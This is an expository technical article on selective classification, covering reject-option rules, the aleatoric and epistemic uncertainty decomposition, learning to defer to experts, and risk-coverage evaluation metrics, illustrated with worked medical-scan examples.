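Here $H$ is the entropy and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In each row the last two entries add up to the first.

This example uses two equally weighted networks and two scans, X and Y. The table gives the probability of "tumour" and the uncertainties under 0/1 loss.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
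|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan X | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Scan Y | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For scan Y, the label "tumour" is never wrong if network 1 is right and is wrong with probability 0.6 if network 2 is right, so its expected loss is 0.3. If the hospital knew which network was right, it would keep "tumour" under network 1 and switch to "clear" under network 2, where "clear" is wrong with probability 0.4. The aleatoric part is the average of the two error probabilities, 0 and 0.4, which is 0.2.

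The model should answer for both scans if the rejection cost is above 0.3 and abstain on both if it is below 0.3. If the hospital compared only the aleatoric part with a rejection cost of 0.25, it would reject X and accept Y, and its average loss on scans like Y would be 0.3 instead of 0.25. If it compared only the epistemic part with that cost, it would accept both, and its average loss on each would be 0.05 higher than if it had rejected them.

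The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the loss. Under log-loss, total uncertainty is 0.611 nats for both scans, and for scan Y it divides into 0.337 aleatoric and 0.274 epistemic. The epistemic share is therefore 45% under log-loss, compared with a third under 0/1 loss. The difference can be even larger. If the networks gave tumour probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, the epistemic part would be zero under 0/1 loss, because both favour "tumour" and learning which is right would not change the label. Under log-loss it would be 0.119 nats, because learning which is right would still change the probability the hospital reports.

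Thresholding total uncertainty has a practical advantage because the split into aleatoric and epistemic parts is hard to estimate. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out that the aleatoric part is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and that it can be far off when there are few data. For example, before the first toss of a coin, a learner who considers every bias equally plausible has a total uncertainty of 0.5 under 0/1 loss, of which 0.25 is aleatoric and 0.25 epistemic. More tosses will remove all the uncertainty if the coin has two heads, and none if it is fair. Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors of this kind even in very simple models that they could update exactly. A threshold on total uncertainty doesn't use the split, so an error that only moves uncertainty from one part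 to the other cannot change the decision.

### Why some authors call Chow's rule "aleatoric"

Chow's original rule thresholds total uncertainty, although Franc and Paplham call it the aleatoric reject-option predictor. They chose the name because Chow assumed that the distribution is known. The posterior then gives all its weight to the true probabilities, so there is no epistemic uncertainty, and total and aleatoric uncertainty both equal $r(x)$. The name is therefore not a reason for a learned model to threshold only its aleatoric uncertainty.

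The name better fits the common practice of training one network and using its probabilities as if they were the true ones, which in effect puts all the posterior's weight on that network. If the hospital had trained only network 1, its total uncertainty for scan Y would be 0 instead of 0.3, and it would accept the scan however low the cost of rejecting it.

Franc and Paplham illustrate the difference with a regression problem. The input $x$ has a standard normal distribution, and the target is $0.5x + 1$ plus noise with variance $v(x) = 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)^2$. The learner knows $v(x)$ and knows that the relation is a straight line, but has to learn the slope and the intercept. The predictive variance, which is the total uncertainty under squared loss, is then

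$$u(x) = v(x) + \underbrace{x^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{slope}) + 2x\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{slope}, \text{intercept}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{intercept})}_{\text{parameter variance}}.$$

The noise variance is the aleatoric part of the total uncertainty, and the parameter variance is the epistemic part. For illustration, suppose that after training the slope and intercept are uncorrelated, each has a posterior variance of 0.05, and a rejection incurs a loss of 2.

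| Input $x$ | Noise variance | Parameter variance | Total variance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.10 | 3.25 | 3.35 | abstain |
| −4 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.59 | predict |
| 0 | 2.66 | 0.05 | 2.71 | abstain |

At $x = 0$, in the middle of the training data, the model estimates the line accurately, but the target is noisy. At $x = -8$ there is hardly any noise, but nearly all the training inputs lie between −3 and 3, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction. The model should abstain at both points. With a threshold of 2, it would accept $x = -8$ if it used only the noise variance, and $x = 0$ if it used only the parameter variance, though the expected squared errors there are 3.35 and 2.71. As the training set grows, the parameter variance shrinks towards zero and the decisions approach those of Chow's rule.

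### The score has to match the loss

Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that a decision-maker can reach given their beliefs, so the measure of total uncertainty depends on the loss. Two hospitals that run the same network on the same scan may need different uncertainty scores because they use the output for different purposes.

A mismatch can reverse the order of two scans. Suppose the labels are "clear", "benign" and "malignant", and the averaged probabilities are as follows.

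| Averaged probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Expected error of the best label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.95 | 0.4 |

The probabilities in the second row are more spread out, so their entropy is higher, but the best label is more likely to be right. If the goal is to minimize errors and a doctor has time to read only one of the two scans, the doctor should read the first. Ranking the scans by entropy would send the doctor the second and leave the model to label the first, with a 0.5 chance of error instead of 0.4. Entropy would be the right score if a hospital passed the model's probabilities on to a surgeon and judged them by log-loss.

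This reversal cannot happen with two labels, because the 0/1, log-loss and Brier versions of total uncertainty all increase as the larger probability falls towards 0.5, so they rank the inputs identically. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) note this in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* and add that the choice of version may also matter little on some larger problems, such as the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10, where the model usually divides most of the probability among only a few labels. They also tested an ensemble of decision trees on a dataset of forest cover types. Matching the uncertainty score to the loss gave the best results there for all three losses, with the clearest gain under 0/1 loss.

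Even with two labels, the threshold has to be in the right units. A rejection cost of 0.3 errors corresponds to an entropy of 0.611 nats. If the hospital set the entropy threshold at 0.3 nats, the model would answer only when the larger probability was above about 0.91, instead of above 0.7.

### The best order in which to accept inputs

Without a rejection cost, the hospital can still choose the order in which the model accepts the scans. Hofman and colleagues prove that accepting them from lowest to highest expected loss minimises the selective risk averaged over all coverages.

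Let the model accept $n$ scans one after another, and let $r_j$ be the conditional risk of the $j$th scan it accepts. After $k$ scans the expected selective risk is the average of $r_1, \dots, r_k$. Averaging over all $k$ and collecting the terms for each scan gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j\, r_j, \qquad b_j = \frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}.$$

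The factors $b_j$ fall as $j$ grows, because a scan that the model accepts earlier counts towards more of the averages. By the rearrangement inequality, the sum of products is smallest when the largest factor multiplies the smallest risk, the second largest factor multiplies the second smallest risk, and so on. The model should therefore accept scans in order of increasing risk.

With three scans, the factors are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. If the risks are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in that order, the selective risk is 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.3, with an average of 0.18. In the reverse order it is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, with an average of 0.43. (The paper's notation is inconsistent at this point. It sorts the inputs from most to least uncertain and then averages the loss over the start of the list, which would be the inputs to reject. The proof uses the order given here.)

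As before, this order also gives the lowest selective risk at every coverage, so the result doesn't depend on weighting all coverages equally.

The hospital does not know the risks $r_j$, but the sum is linear in them, so averaging it over the posterior replaces each $r_j$ with its posterior mean, which is the scan's total uncertainty. This works even if the networks' errors are linked across scans, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Given its beliefs, the hospital therefore does best to accept scans in order of increasing total uncertainty, computed with the loss it cares about. Hofman and colleagues question the common practice of judging aleatoric and epistemic scores by their performance in selective prediction, since neither estimates the quantity the task requires.

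### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail: beliefs match reality, the hospital can make decisions one at a time, the rejection cost does not depend on what the hospital could learn, and the aim is to minimize expected loss.

The most obvious weakness is that the model's beliefs may be wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that a decision can be Bayes-optimal even if the beliefs behind it are inaccurate. They show that total uncertainty is the best estimate of the true expected loss in terms of squared error, but only under the model's own beliefs, so it may be inaccurate. A posterior cannot give any weight to a possibility that the developers left out. If the true relation in the regression example bends outside the range of the training data, more data will shrink the parameter variance at $x = -8$ towards zero, but the error there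 may stay large. Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify this uncertainty about the type of model as epistemic, but a posterior over straight lines does not include it.

A poorly calibrated model can still make the right decision, because an error in its total uncertainty $u(x)$ matters only when $u(x)$ and the true conditional risk $r(x)$ are on opposite sides of the threshold $c$. The hospital's expected loss then rises by $|r(x) - c|$. Scan B from the first section had a total uncertainty of 0.40 and a true conditional risk of 0.65. With $c = 0.5$, the model wrongly answers, which raises the expected loss by 0.15. With $c = 0.3$, it correctly rejects the scan despite the error.

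Deciding on each scan separately is justified only if the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual scans. If the model labels 100 scans like X "tumour", the hospital can expect about 30 errors. If it labels 100 scans like Y "tumour", it makes either no errors or about 60, depending on which network is right. The expected number is also 30, so a hospital that pays a fixed amount per error has no reason to prefer either batch. But if a regulator would withdraw the software after more than 50 errors, the batch like Y has nearly a one in two chance of causing a withdrawal, while the batch like X has almost none.

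The rejection cost can depend on what the hospital learns if the doctor's diagnosis goes back into the model. Let $c = 0.35$, so that the model should answer for both X and Y, and suppose it sends Y to the doctor all the same. With probability 0.3 the doctor finds no tumour. That rules out network 1, and on the next scan like Y the hospital would rather pay 0.35 to reject than accept an error rate of 0.4. With probability 0.7 the doctor finds a tumour. The weight of network 2 then falls from 1/2 to 2/7, and the expected loss of answering "tumour" on the next such scan falls to 0.171. On average the next scan costs

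$$0.3 \times 0.35 + 0.7 \times 0.171 = 0.225$$

instead of 0.3. The saving of 0.075 is more than the extra 0.05 that it costs to reject Y now, so the hospital should reject Y if it expects even one more scan like it. A diagnosis for scan X teaches it nothing about the two networks, because they agree, so the model should answer. Kyburg's lost information now affects the decision.

Bickford Smith and colleagues call such a gain the expected uncertainty reduction, which is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the new data. It depends on the loss, how people will gather the data, and how the model will learn from them. In the active-learning experiments they report, choosing inputs to label by the log-loss version of epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing them by total entropy. This result is not evidence against thresholding total uncertainty when the model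 only abstains, because active learning and abstention have different aims.

The last assumption is that the hospital wants to minimise expected loss. If it wanted to minimise regret, it would threshold the epistemic part of the uncertainty instead. An aim that isn't a plain average can break the derivation at its first step. In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, Van Oosten and Wang (2026) give the example of expected shortfall, which banks use to measure market risk. It is the average loss over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, here the worst half. For scan X and the label "tumour", errors make up 0.3 of that 0.5, so the expected shortfall is 0.6. For scan Y and the same label, it is 0 under network 1 and 1 under network 2, with an average of 0.5. It is 0.6 if the hospital averages the networks' probabilities first, so the order of averaging matters.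 Averaging the shortfalls would make Y look safer than X, although the hospital knows less about Y.

Van Oosten and Wang suggest a different approach for a decision-maker who dislikes not knowing the probabilities. The hospital lets the weight of each network vary within a range around its posterior value, and judges each label by its worst expected loss over that range. The stronger the hospital's dislike, the wider the range. If each weight can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst expected loss of "tumour" is still 0.3 for scan X but 0.36 for scan Y, so with $c = 0.35$ the model answers for X and abstains on Y. If the hospital has no such dislike, the range shrinks to the posterior weights and the rule is again to threshold total uncertainty.

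## When the objective calls for another score

Total uncertainty is the right score for a hospital that wants to minimise its expected loss. A hospital with a different aim may need a different score, even if all its probabilities are right.

### Charging the model only for avoidable loss

Suppose the hospital accepts that some scans are ambiguous, and blames the model only for errors that a perfectly informed reader would have avoided. Franc and Paplham turn this aim into what they call the epistemic reject option. Let $H(x)$ be the model's label for a scan and $h_w(x)$ the best label if network $w$ gives the true probabilities. The loss is

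$$\begin{cases} \ell(H(x), y) - \ell(h_w(x), y) & \text{if the model predicts,} \\ \delta & \text{if it abstains.} \end{cases}$$

The first line can be negative for a single patient. In the previous section's example of scan Y, two equally weighted networks gave tumour probabilities of 1.0 and 0.4. If network 2 is right, the best label is "clear", and the model's label, "tumour", is worse with probability 0.6 and better with probability 0.4, so the average loss is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If network 1 is right, "tumour" is the best label and the loss is 0. The average over both networks is 0.1, which is the epistemic uncertainty of scan Y.

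In the general proof, the subtracted term does not depend on the model's label, so the best label is still the one with the lowest expected loss under the averaged probabilities. With that label, the first term averages to the total uncertainty and the subtracted term to the aleatoric uncertainty. The average penalty for predicting is therefore their difference, the epistemic uncertainty, and the model should predict when this is at most $\delta$.

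This rule accepts a scan with a tumour probability of 0.5 under every network, whatever the value of $\delta$, although the predicted label will be wrong half the time. If we add the aleatoric part to both sides of the rule, the model predicts when its total uncertainty is at most the aleatoric part plus $\delta$. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost that rises with the ambiguity of the scan. With $\delta = 0.05$, the rejection cost is 0.35 for scan X, where both networks gave a probability of 0.7, and 0.25 for scan Y. Such a cost makes sense if somebody else has to label the rejected scan and faces the same ambiguity.

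*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) had already proposed the average of this gap over all inputs as a formal definition of epistemic uncertainty. Franc and Paplham derived the gap for each individual input from a rejection problem. They also simulated a model learning a cubic polynomial from noisy data. Over 3,000 trials, the epistemic score gave the lowest regret at every training set size. Total uncertainty did almost as well when data were scarce, because most of it was then epistemic. With plenty of data, it did about as badly as the aleatoric part alone. They could calculate the epistemic part exactly in this simple model, which nobody can do for a deep network.

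A hospital would also struggle to check such a score. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) argues that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth, because it is not a property of the data. The regret does have a definite value, but a hospital cannot measure it with only one confirmed diagnosis per scan.

### Limits on both risk and regret

A hospital may require that at most 5% of the model's labels be wrong, while a regulator also requires that the model's error rate be at most one percentage point above that of a perfectly informed reader. Paplhám and colleagues prove that, with both limits in place, the optimal score is a weighted sum of the two parts of the risk.

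Write $A(x)$ for the expected loss of the best label and $E(x)$ for the regret, so that $r(x) = A(x) + E(x)$. The hospital wants the highest coverage for which the selective risk is at most $\beta$ and the average regret on accepted scans is at most $\gamma$. Let $\phi^*$ be that coverage. The best selection function $g$ then also solves

$$\max_g\ \mathbb{E}[g(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[g(x)\,r(x)] \le \beta\phi^*, \quad \mathbb{E}[g(x)\,E(x)] \le \gamma\phi^*.$$

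If another function met these limits with higher coverage, dividing by that coverage would give averages below $\beta$ and $\gamma$. That function would then do better than the best function in the original problem, which is impossible.

Everything in the new problem is linear in $g$, so the method of Lagrange multipliers applies. It puts a price on each limit, $\mu \ge 0$ for the risk and $\nu \ge 0$ for the regret, and the price is zero if the limit leaves room to spare. The best $g$ maximises

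$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,\big(1 - \mu\, r(x) - \nu\, E(x)\big)\big].$$

The model should accept a scan when the inner bracket is positive. Replacing $r(x)$ by $A(x) + E(x)$ turns this condition into $\mu A(x) + (\mu + \nu) E(x) < 1$. Dividing by $2\mu + \nu$, so that the weights add up to 1, gives

$$(1 - \lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) < \tau, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mu + \nu}{2\mu + \nu}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{2\mu + \nu}.$$

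Here $\lambda$ is a weight, no longer the error limit of Chow's bounded problem. If only the risk limit matters, $\nu = 0$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, so the score is half the total and ranks scans in the same order. If only the regret limit matters, $\mu = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, so the score is the regret.

The weight $\lambda$ cannot fall below 1/2 because avoidable loss counts towards both of the hospital's limits, while unavoidable loss counts only towards the risk limit. A unit of regret therefore counts at least as much as a unit of $A(x)$. The aleatoric part alone would require $\lambda = 0$, so it is not the best score for any pair of limits.

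Suppose the hospital has 60 easy scans with $A = 0.01$ and no regret, 20 ambiguous scans with $A = 0.20$ and no regret, and 20 scans of a rare type with $A = 0.06$ and $E = 0.08$. The limits are $\beta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$.

| Limits in force | $\lambda$ | Easy accepted | Ambiguous accepted | Rare accepted | Selective risk | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 0.50 | 60 | 4 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
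| Regret only | 1.00 | 60 | 20 | 11.4 | 0.068 | 0.010 |
| Both | 0.64 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

With the risk limit alone, the model accepts the rare scans first, because their total risk of 0.14 is below 0.20. With the regret limit alone, it accepts all the ambiguous scans first and breaks the 5% limit on errors. With both limits, the multipliers are $\mu = 5$ and $\nu = 3.75$. These give the ambiguous and rare scans the same score, and the model accepts half of each.

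The theorem assumes that such ties have probability zero. Under 0/1 loss they are common, since the regret is zero wherever the model gives the best label. The model may then have to accept only some of the tied scans, as in Chow's bounded problems. Paplhám and colleagues also show that the same family of scores is optimal if the hospital fixes the coverage and minimises either the risk or the regret while limiting the other.

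The hospital's limits and the mix of scans that arrive determine the weight $\lambda$, so a change in the mix can change how two patients rank against each other. With a single limit, it can only move the threshold. The theorem uses the true values of $A(x)$ and $E(x)$, but if the hospital sets its limits on averages under its own beliefs, the same argument holds with the model's aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty instead. On most of the datasets with repeated labels that Paplhám and colleagues tested, the true risk and the regret ordered the inputs so similarly that the weight hardly mattered.

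### Deferring to an expert

So far the cost of a rejection has not depended on how well the doctor reads the scan. When the hospital defers to a doctor and counts the doctor's errors too, deferring costs the doctor's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Let $r_{\text{exp}}(x)$ be the expert's conditional risk and $k$ the asking cost. The hospital should defer when

$$r(x) > r_{\text{exp}}(x) + k.$$

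Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule for 0/1 loss with no penalty for asking the expert. The system defers if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the best classifier. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the rule for any loss and any fixed model. If the expert's loss is the same for every input, the problem becomes Chow's.

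Suppose the doctor knows the true label probabilities, and asking the doctor adds 0.05 to the loss. The doctor still cannot be certain of the diagnosis, so the doctor's expected loss is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, 0.3 for scan X and 0.2 for scan Y. The model's own label has an expected loss of 0.30 on either scan. Deferring has an expected loss of 0.35 on X and 0.25 on Y, so the model should answer on X and defer on Y. The two scans have the same total uncertainty, but only Y's epistemic part, 0.1, exceeds the 0.05 added by asking. With such an expert, the deferral rule is exactly the epistemic reject option with $\delta = k$.

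Real doctors also have some regret. If the doctor sees the same image as the model, the aleatoric part cancels, and the hospital should defer when the model's regret exceeds the doctor's by more than $k$. A doctor with a regret of 0.08 on scans like Y would have an expected loss of 0.28, and asking would raise it to 0.33. The model should therefore keep scan Y, even though the model's epistemic uncertainty is 0.1.

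A doctor may also know more than the image shows. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert with side information, such as a patient's history. If the doctor can order a biopsy that is always right, the doctor's risk is zero everywhere, and the hospital should defer whenever total uncertainty exceeds 0.05, as it does for both X and Y. More generally, if the expert has a constant error rate $e_0$, the rule is to defer when $r(x) > e_0 + k$. This is a threshold on the true conditional risk, which the model estimates by total uncertainty.

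A constant error rate is sufficient but not necessary. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues study a model that can pass inputs to a second model that uses more compute. They show that deferring the inputs on which the first model is least confident is optimal at every deferral rate if ranking inputs by the first model's risk gives the same order as ranking them by the difference between the two models' risks. An expert who makes half as many errors as the model on every kind of scan satisfies this condition, since the difference is then $r(x)/2$.

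The condition fails for specialists. Suppose the model is wrong with probability 0.40 on a bone scan and 0.20 on a lung scan, while a lung specialist is wrong with probability 0.45 on the bone scan and 0.02 on the lung scan. A threshold on total uncertainty defers the bone scan first, which adds 0.05 expected errors, while deferring the lung scan would save 0.18. Label noise causes a similar problem. If the recorded labels of some inputs are random, the first model has high total uncertainty on those inputs and defers them, but the second model can do no better than chance on them either.

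### Learning when the expert does better

The hospital rarely knows $r_{\text{exp}}(x)$, but it may have records of what doctors decided on past scans. Mozannar and Sontag use such records to train a classifier with one extra output for "defer". The training loss for a scan with true label $y$ is

$$-\log q_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x),$$

where $m$ is the doctor's label, the $q$'s are softmax outputs that add up to 1, and the second term appears only when the doctor was right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each label's output becomes proportional to its probability, and the extra output to the doctor's chance of being right. If a tumour has probability 0.7 and the doctor is right with probability 0.8, the outputs for "tumour", "clear" and "defer" are 0.7/1.8 = 0.39, 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. The largest is "defer", as the rule requires.

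Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also helps when the model is too simple to fit every patient. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups, in which the expert labels the larger group perfectly and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and may fit neither. With joint training, the deferral rule can send the larger group to the expert, and the classifier can fit the smaller group well. No threshold on the first classifier's uncertainty can recover this solution, because it requires a different classifier.

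When the model is already fixed, as it often is, Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small additional model to predict how much more often the second model is right than the first, and defer when the prediction exceeds the cost of asking. The hospital can change that cost without retraining. They found that such rules did much better than a confidence threshold when the second model was a specialist and when the labels were noisy. With several experts, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) shows that the best decision is to ask the expert most likely to be right, unless the model's largest label probability is at least as high as that expert's probability of being right.

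### Predicting, deferring and abstaining together

A hospital may have a choice between asking a doctor and giving no answer for now, for example by repeating the scan in three months. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) combines these choices, with an expert who knows the true label distribution. The loss is $A(x) + E(x)$ for predicting, $A(x) + k$ for deferring to the expert, and a fixed amount, here 0.28, for abstaining.

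| Scan | Predict | Defer ($k = 0.05$) | Abstain | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 | abstain |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 | defer |

Abstaining is best when the other two options both have a loss above 0.28, which tends to happen when aleatoric uncertainty is large. Peale and colleagues argue that systems that defer on low confidence waste expert calls on inputs like X.

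Ordinary calibration constrains only averages, so it cannot separate the two scans. If the model gives 100 scans a tumour probability of 0.7, it is calibrated whether they all have a true probability of 0.7 or half have 1.0 and half 0.4. Peale and colleagues require higher-order calibration, which means that the model predicts a mixture of label distributions and that this mixture matches the true one among inputs with the same prediction. One label per scan does not reveal the mixture, because 70% of the labels are "tumour" in both cases. Two independent labels per scan give some evidence, because they agree with probability 0.58 in the first case (0.7² + 0.3²) and 0.76 in the second.

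Given such a predictor, Peale and colleagues prove that their rule does nearly as well as the best rule that uses only the weaker model's output. The guarantee holds for all bounded proper losses and all penalties for asking and abstaining at once, without retraining. In their experiments, the method sometimes did no better than simpler ones, and they expect a benefit mainly when the two kinds of uncertainty are not strongly correlated. Many hospitals will also be unable to use the method because it needs several labels per input.

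### Harm from any source or only avoidable harm

The argument for total uncertainty is that a missed tumour harms the patient just as much when every other reader would have missed it too. Limiting regret does not limit the number of errors. A model that labels 100 scans like X "tumour" has zero regret but makes about 30 errors, and someone who reads only the labels gets no warning of them.

Rejecting a scan, on the other hand, uses resources, which are wasted if nobody can do better with it. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* about language models that carry out long tasks with tools. They argue that the decision to step in should depend on whether it would change the outcome, which the probability of failure does not measure.

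Clinicians seem to want software to handle the two kinds of uncertainty differently. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about software that prescribes drugs, described an aleatoric and an epistemic case without using those terms. About 60% of respondents said that the two called for fundamentally different approaches. In the aleatoric case, 15.3% wanted the system to abstain and 71.0% preferred a summary of the competing options. In the epistemic case, fewer than half (46.9%) preferred abstention, and 36.9% preferred the summary. The survey measured stated preferences, not patient outcomes. Still, the preference for a summary suggests that ambiguous cases call for more options than giving one label or abstaining.

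For a hospital that does have to choose, the right choice depends mostly on what happens to a rejected scan. In the example with 60 easy, 20 ambiguous and 20 rare scans, the risk limit alone made the model reject 16 ambiguous scans. A doctor who sees the same images and knows the true probabilities will do no better than the model on these scans, so reading them prevents no errors on average. Reading 16 rare scans instead would prevent 16 × 0.08 = 1.3 expected errors. But if every rejected patient gets a biopsy that is always right, rejecting the 16 ambiguous scans prevents 16 × 0.20 = 3.2 expected errors, compared with 16 × 0.14 = 2.2 for 16 rare ones, so the hospital should rank by total uncertainty.

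## Risk-coverage curves and the measures drawn from them

A hospital choosing among several confidence scores can test each one on scans with confirmed diagnoses. For each score, it sorts the scans from highest to lowest confidence, accepts them one at a time, and records the selective risk after each one. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

Suppose the model labels ten scans, and the wrong labels are the ones with the fourth and ninth highest confidence.

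| Scans accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.222 | 0.200 |

The curve jumps at each error, then falls as correct answers are added. At full coverage it always equals the classifier's overall error rate, here 0.2, whichever score is used to rank the scans. The left end is noisy because it is computed from few scans.

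### From the curve to a single number

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average of these selective risks. If $R_k$ is the selective risk after $k$ of $n$ scans, then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k = \frac{0 + 0 + 0 + 0.250 + \dots + 0.200}{10} = 0.131.$$

A lower AURC is better, but a value of 0.131 means little by itself. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, points out that a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its score perfectly separates right predictions from wrong ones. For example, if five of ten predictions are wrong and all five are ranked last, the AURC is 0.177.

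With a perfect ordering, both errors would come last and the AURC would be 0.031. With a random ordering, the expected selective risk would be 0.2 at every coverage, so the expected AURC would also be 0.2. Excess AURC is the actual AURC minus the AURC of the perfect ordering, 0.131 − 0.031 = 0.100. Normalised AURC is this excess divided by the difference between the random and perfect AURCs, 0.100/0.169 = 0.59.

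Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs, including rejected ones. The result, which they call generalised risk, equals selective risk times coverage. Its average over all coverages is the AUGRC. In the example, generalised risk is 0.1 from the fourth scan to the eighth and 0.2 for the last two, so the AUGRC is (5 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2)/10 = 0.09.

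The AUROC for error detection is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones here form 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. Three right answers rank above the first error and seven above the second, so the AUROC is 10/16 = 0.625.

| Measure | Example | Perfect ordering | Random ordering | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
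| AURC | 0.131 | 0.031 | 0.200 | accuracy and ordering, above all few errors at high confidence |
| Excess AURC | 0.100 | 0 | 0.169 | ordering, but its scale depends on accuracy |
| Normalised AURC | 0.59 | 0 | 1 | ordering, above all few errors at high confidence |
| AUGRC | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.11 | accuracy and ordering |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 | ordering only |

AURC and AUGRC differ in how they weight errors by rank. An error at rank $k$ adds $b_k/n$ to the AURC and $(n - k + 1)/n^2$ to the AUGRC, where $b_k = 1/k + \dots + 1/n$ is the factor from Hofman and colleagues' proof.

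In a test set of 10,000 inputs, an error at rank 1 adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to the AUGRC.

### A better model with a worse ordering

Suppose another model makes only one error on the same ten scans, at rank 5. Its AURC is 0.085, compared with 0.131 for the first model. But only four of its nine right answers rank above the error, so its AUROC is 0.44, which is worse than random. Its normalised AURC of 0.83 is also worse than the first model's. The second model has the lower AURC because it makes fewer errors, even though its score is poor at separating its one error from its right answers.

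Excess AURC also favours the more accurate model, by 0.075 to 0.100, although it is meant to remove the effect of accuracy. Traub and colleagues therefore do not accept it as a pure measure of ordering.

Here the AURC correctly identifies the better complete system for a hospital to choose, because the more accurate model has an equal or lower selective risk at every coverage. But it misidentifies which score orders a model's predictions better. A researcher who wants to know this can most simply avoid the error by comparing the scores on the same classifier. Excess and normalised AURC then always rank the scores in the same order as AURC.

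### The criticism of AURC

Traub and colleagues object mainly to how much weight AURC gives to errors at high confidence. They require a measure to improve whenever either accuracy or AUROC improves while the other stays fixed. AURC can violate this requirement, as an example with two more models on ten scans shows.

| | Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
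| Model C | 1, 10 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| Model D | 4, 5, 6 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

Model D is less accurate and has a lower AUROC, but has a better AURC. Traub and colleagues found a similar reversal on the image dataset CIFAR-10, where a few confident errors determined the result. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may amplify label noise. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

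AUGRC avoids such reversals because, for 0/1 loss, it depends only on accuracy $a$ and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2.$$

Both terms have a simple meaning. If we draw two inputs at random from a large test set, AUGRC is the probability that the first is an error and has the higher confidence. (Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that both are errors, or that one is an error and has the higher confidence. That probability is twice the AUGRC.)

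The formula gives 0.08 instead of 0.09 for the original ten scans. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) explains that the formula matches the area under straight lines drawn between the points of the curve, while the earlier sum uses the height at the right-hand end of each step. The difference is the error rate divided by $2n$, here 0.01. It is negligible in large test sets but can change a close comparison.

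Model D has the better AURC, although model C has the better AUROC. Model D makes no error on its three most confident scans, while model C is wrong about its most confident one. Model D has the lower selective risk up to a coverage of 0.3, and model C has the lower risk from 0.5 upwards. A hospital that wants to automate only the easiest third of its scans should choose model D. The disagreement is a flaw in AURC only if AUROC is the right standard for ordering predictions, and AUROC doesn't give extra weight to the most confident ones.

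*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) uses excess AURC to measure how well malware detectors rank their own errors. The detector with the best F1 score, a standard measure of detection performance, never had the lowest excess AURC.

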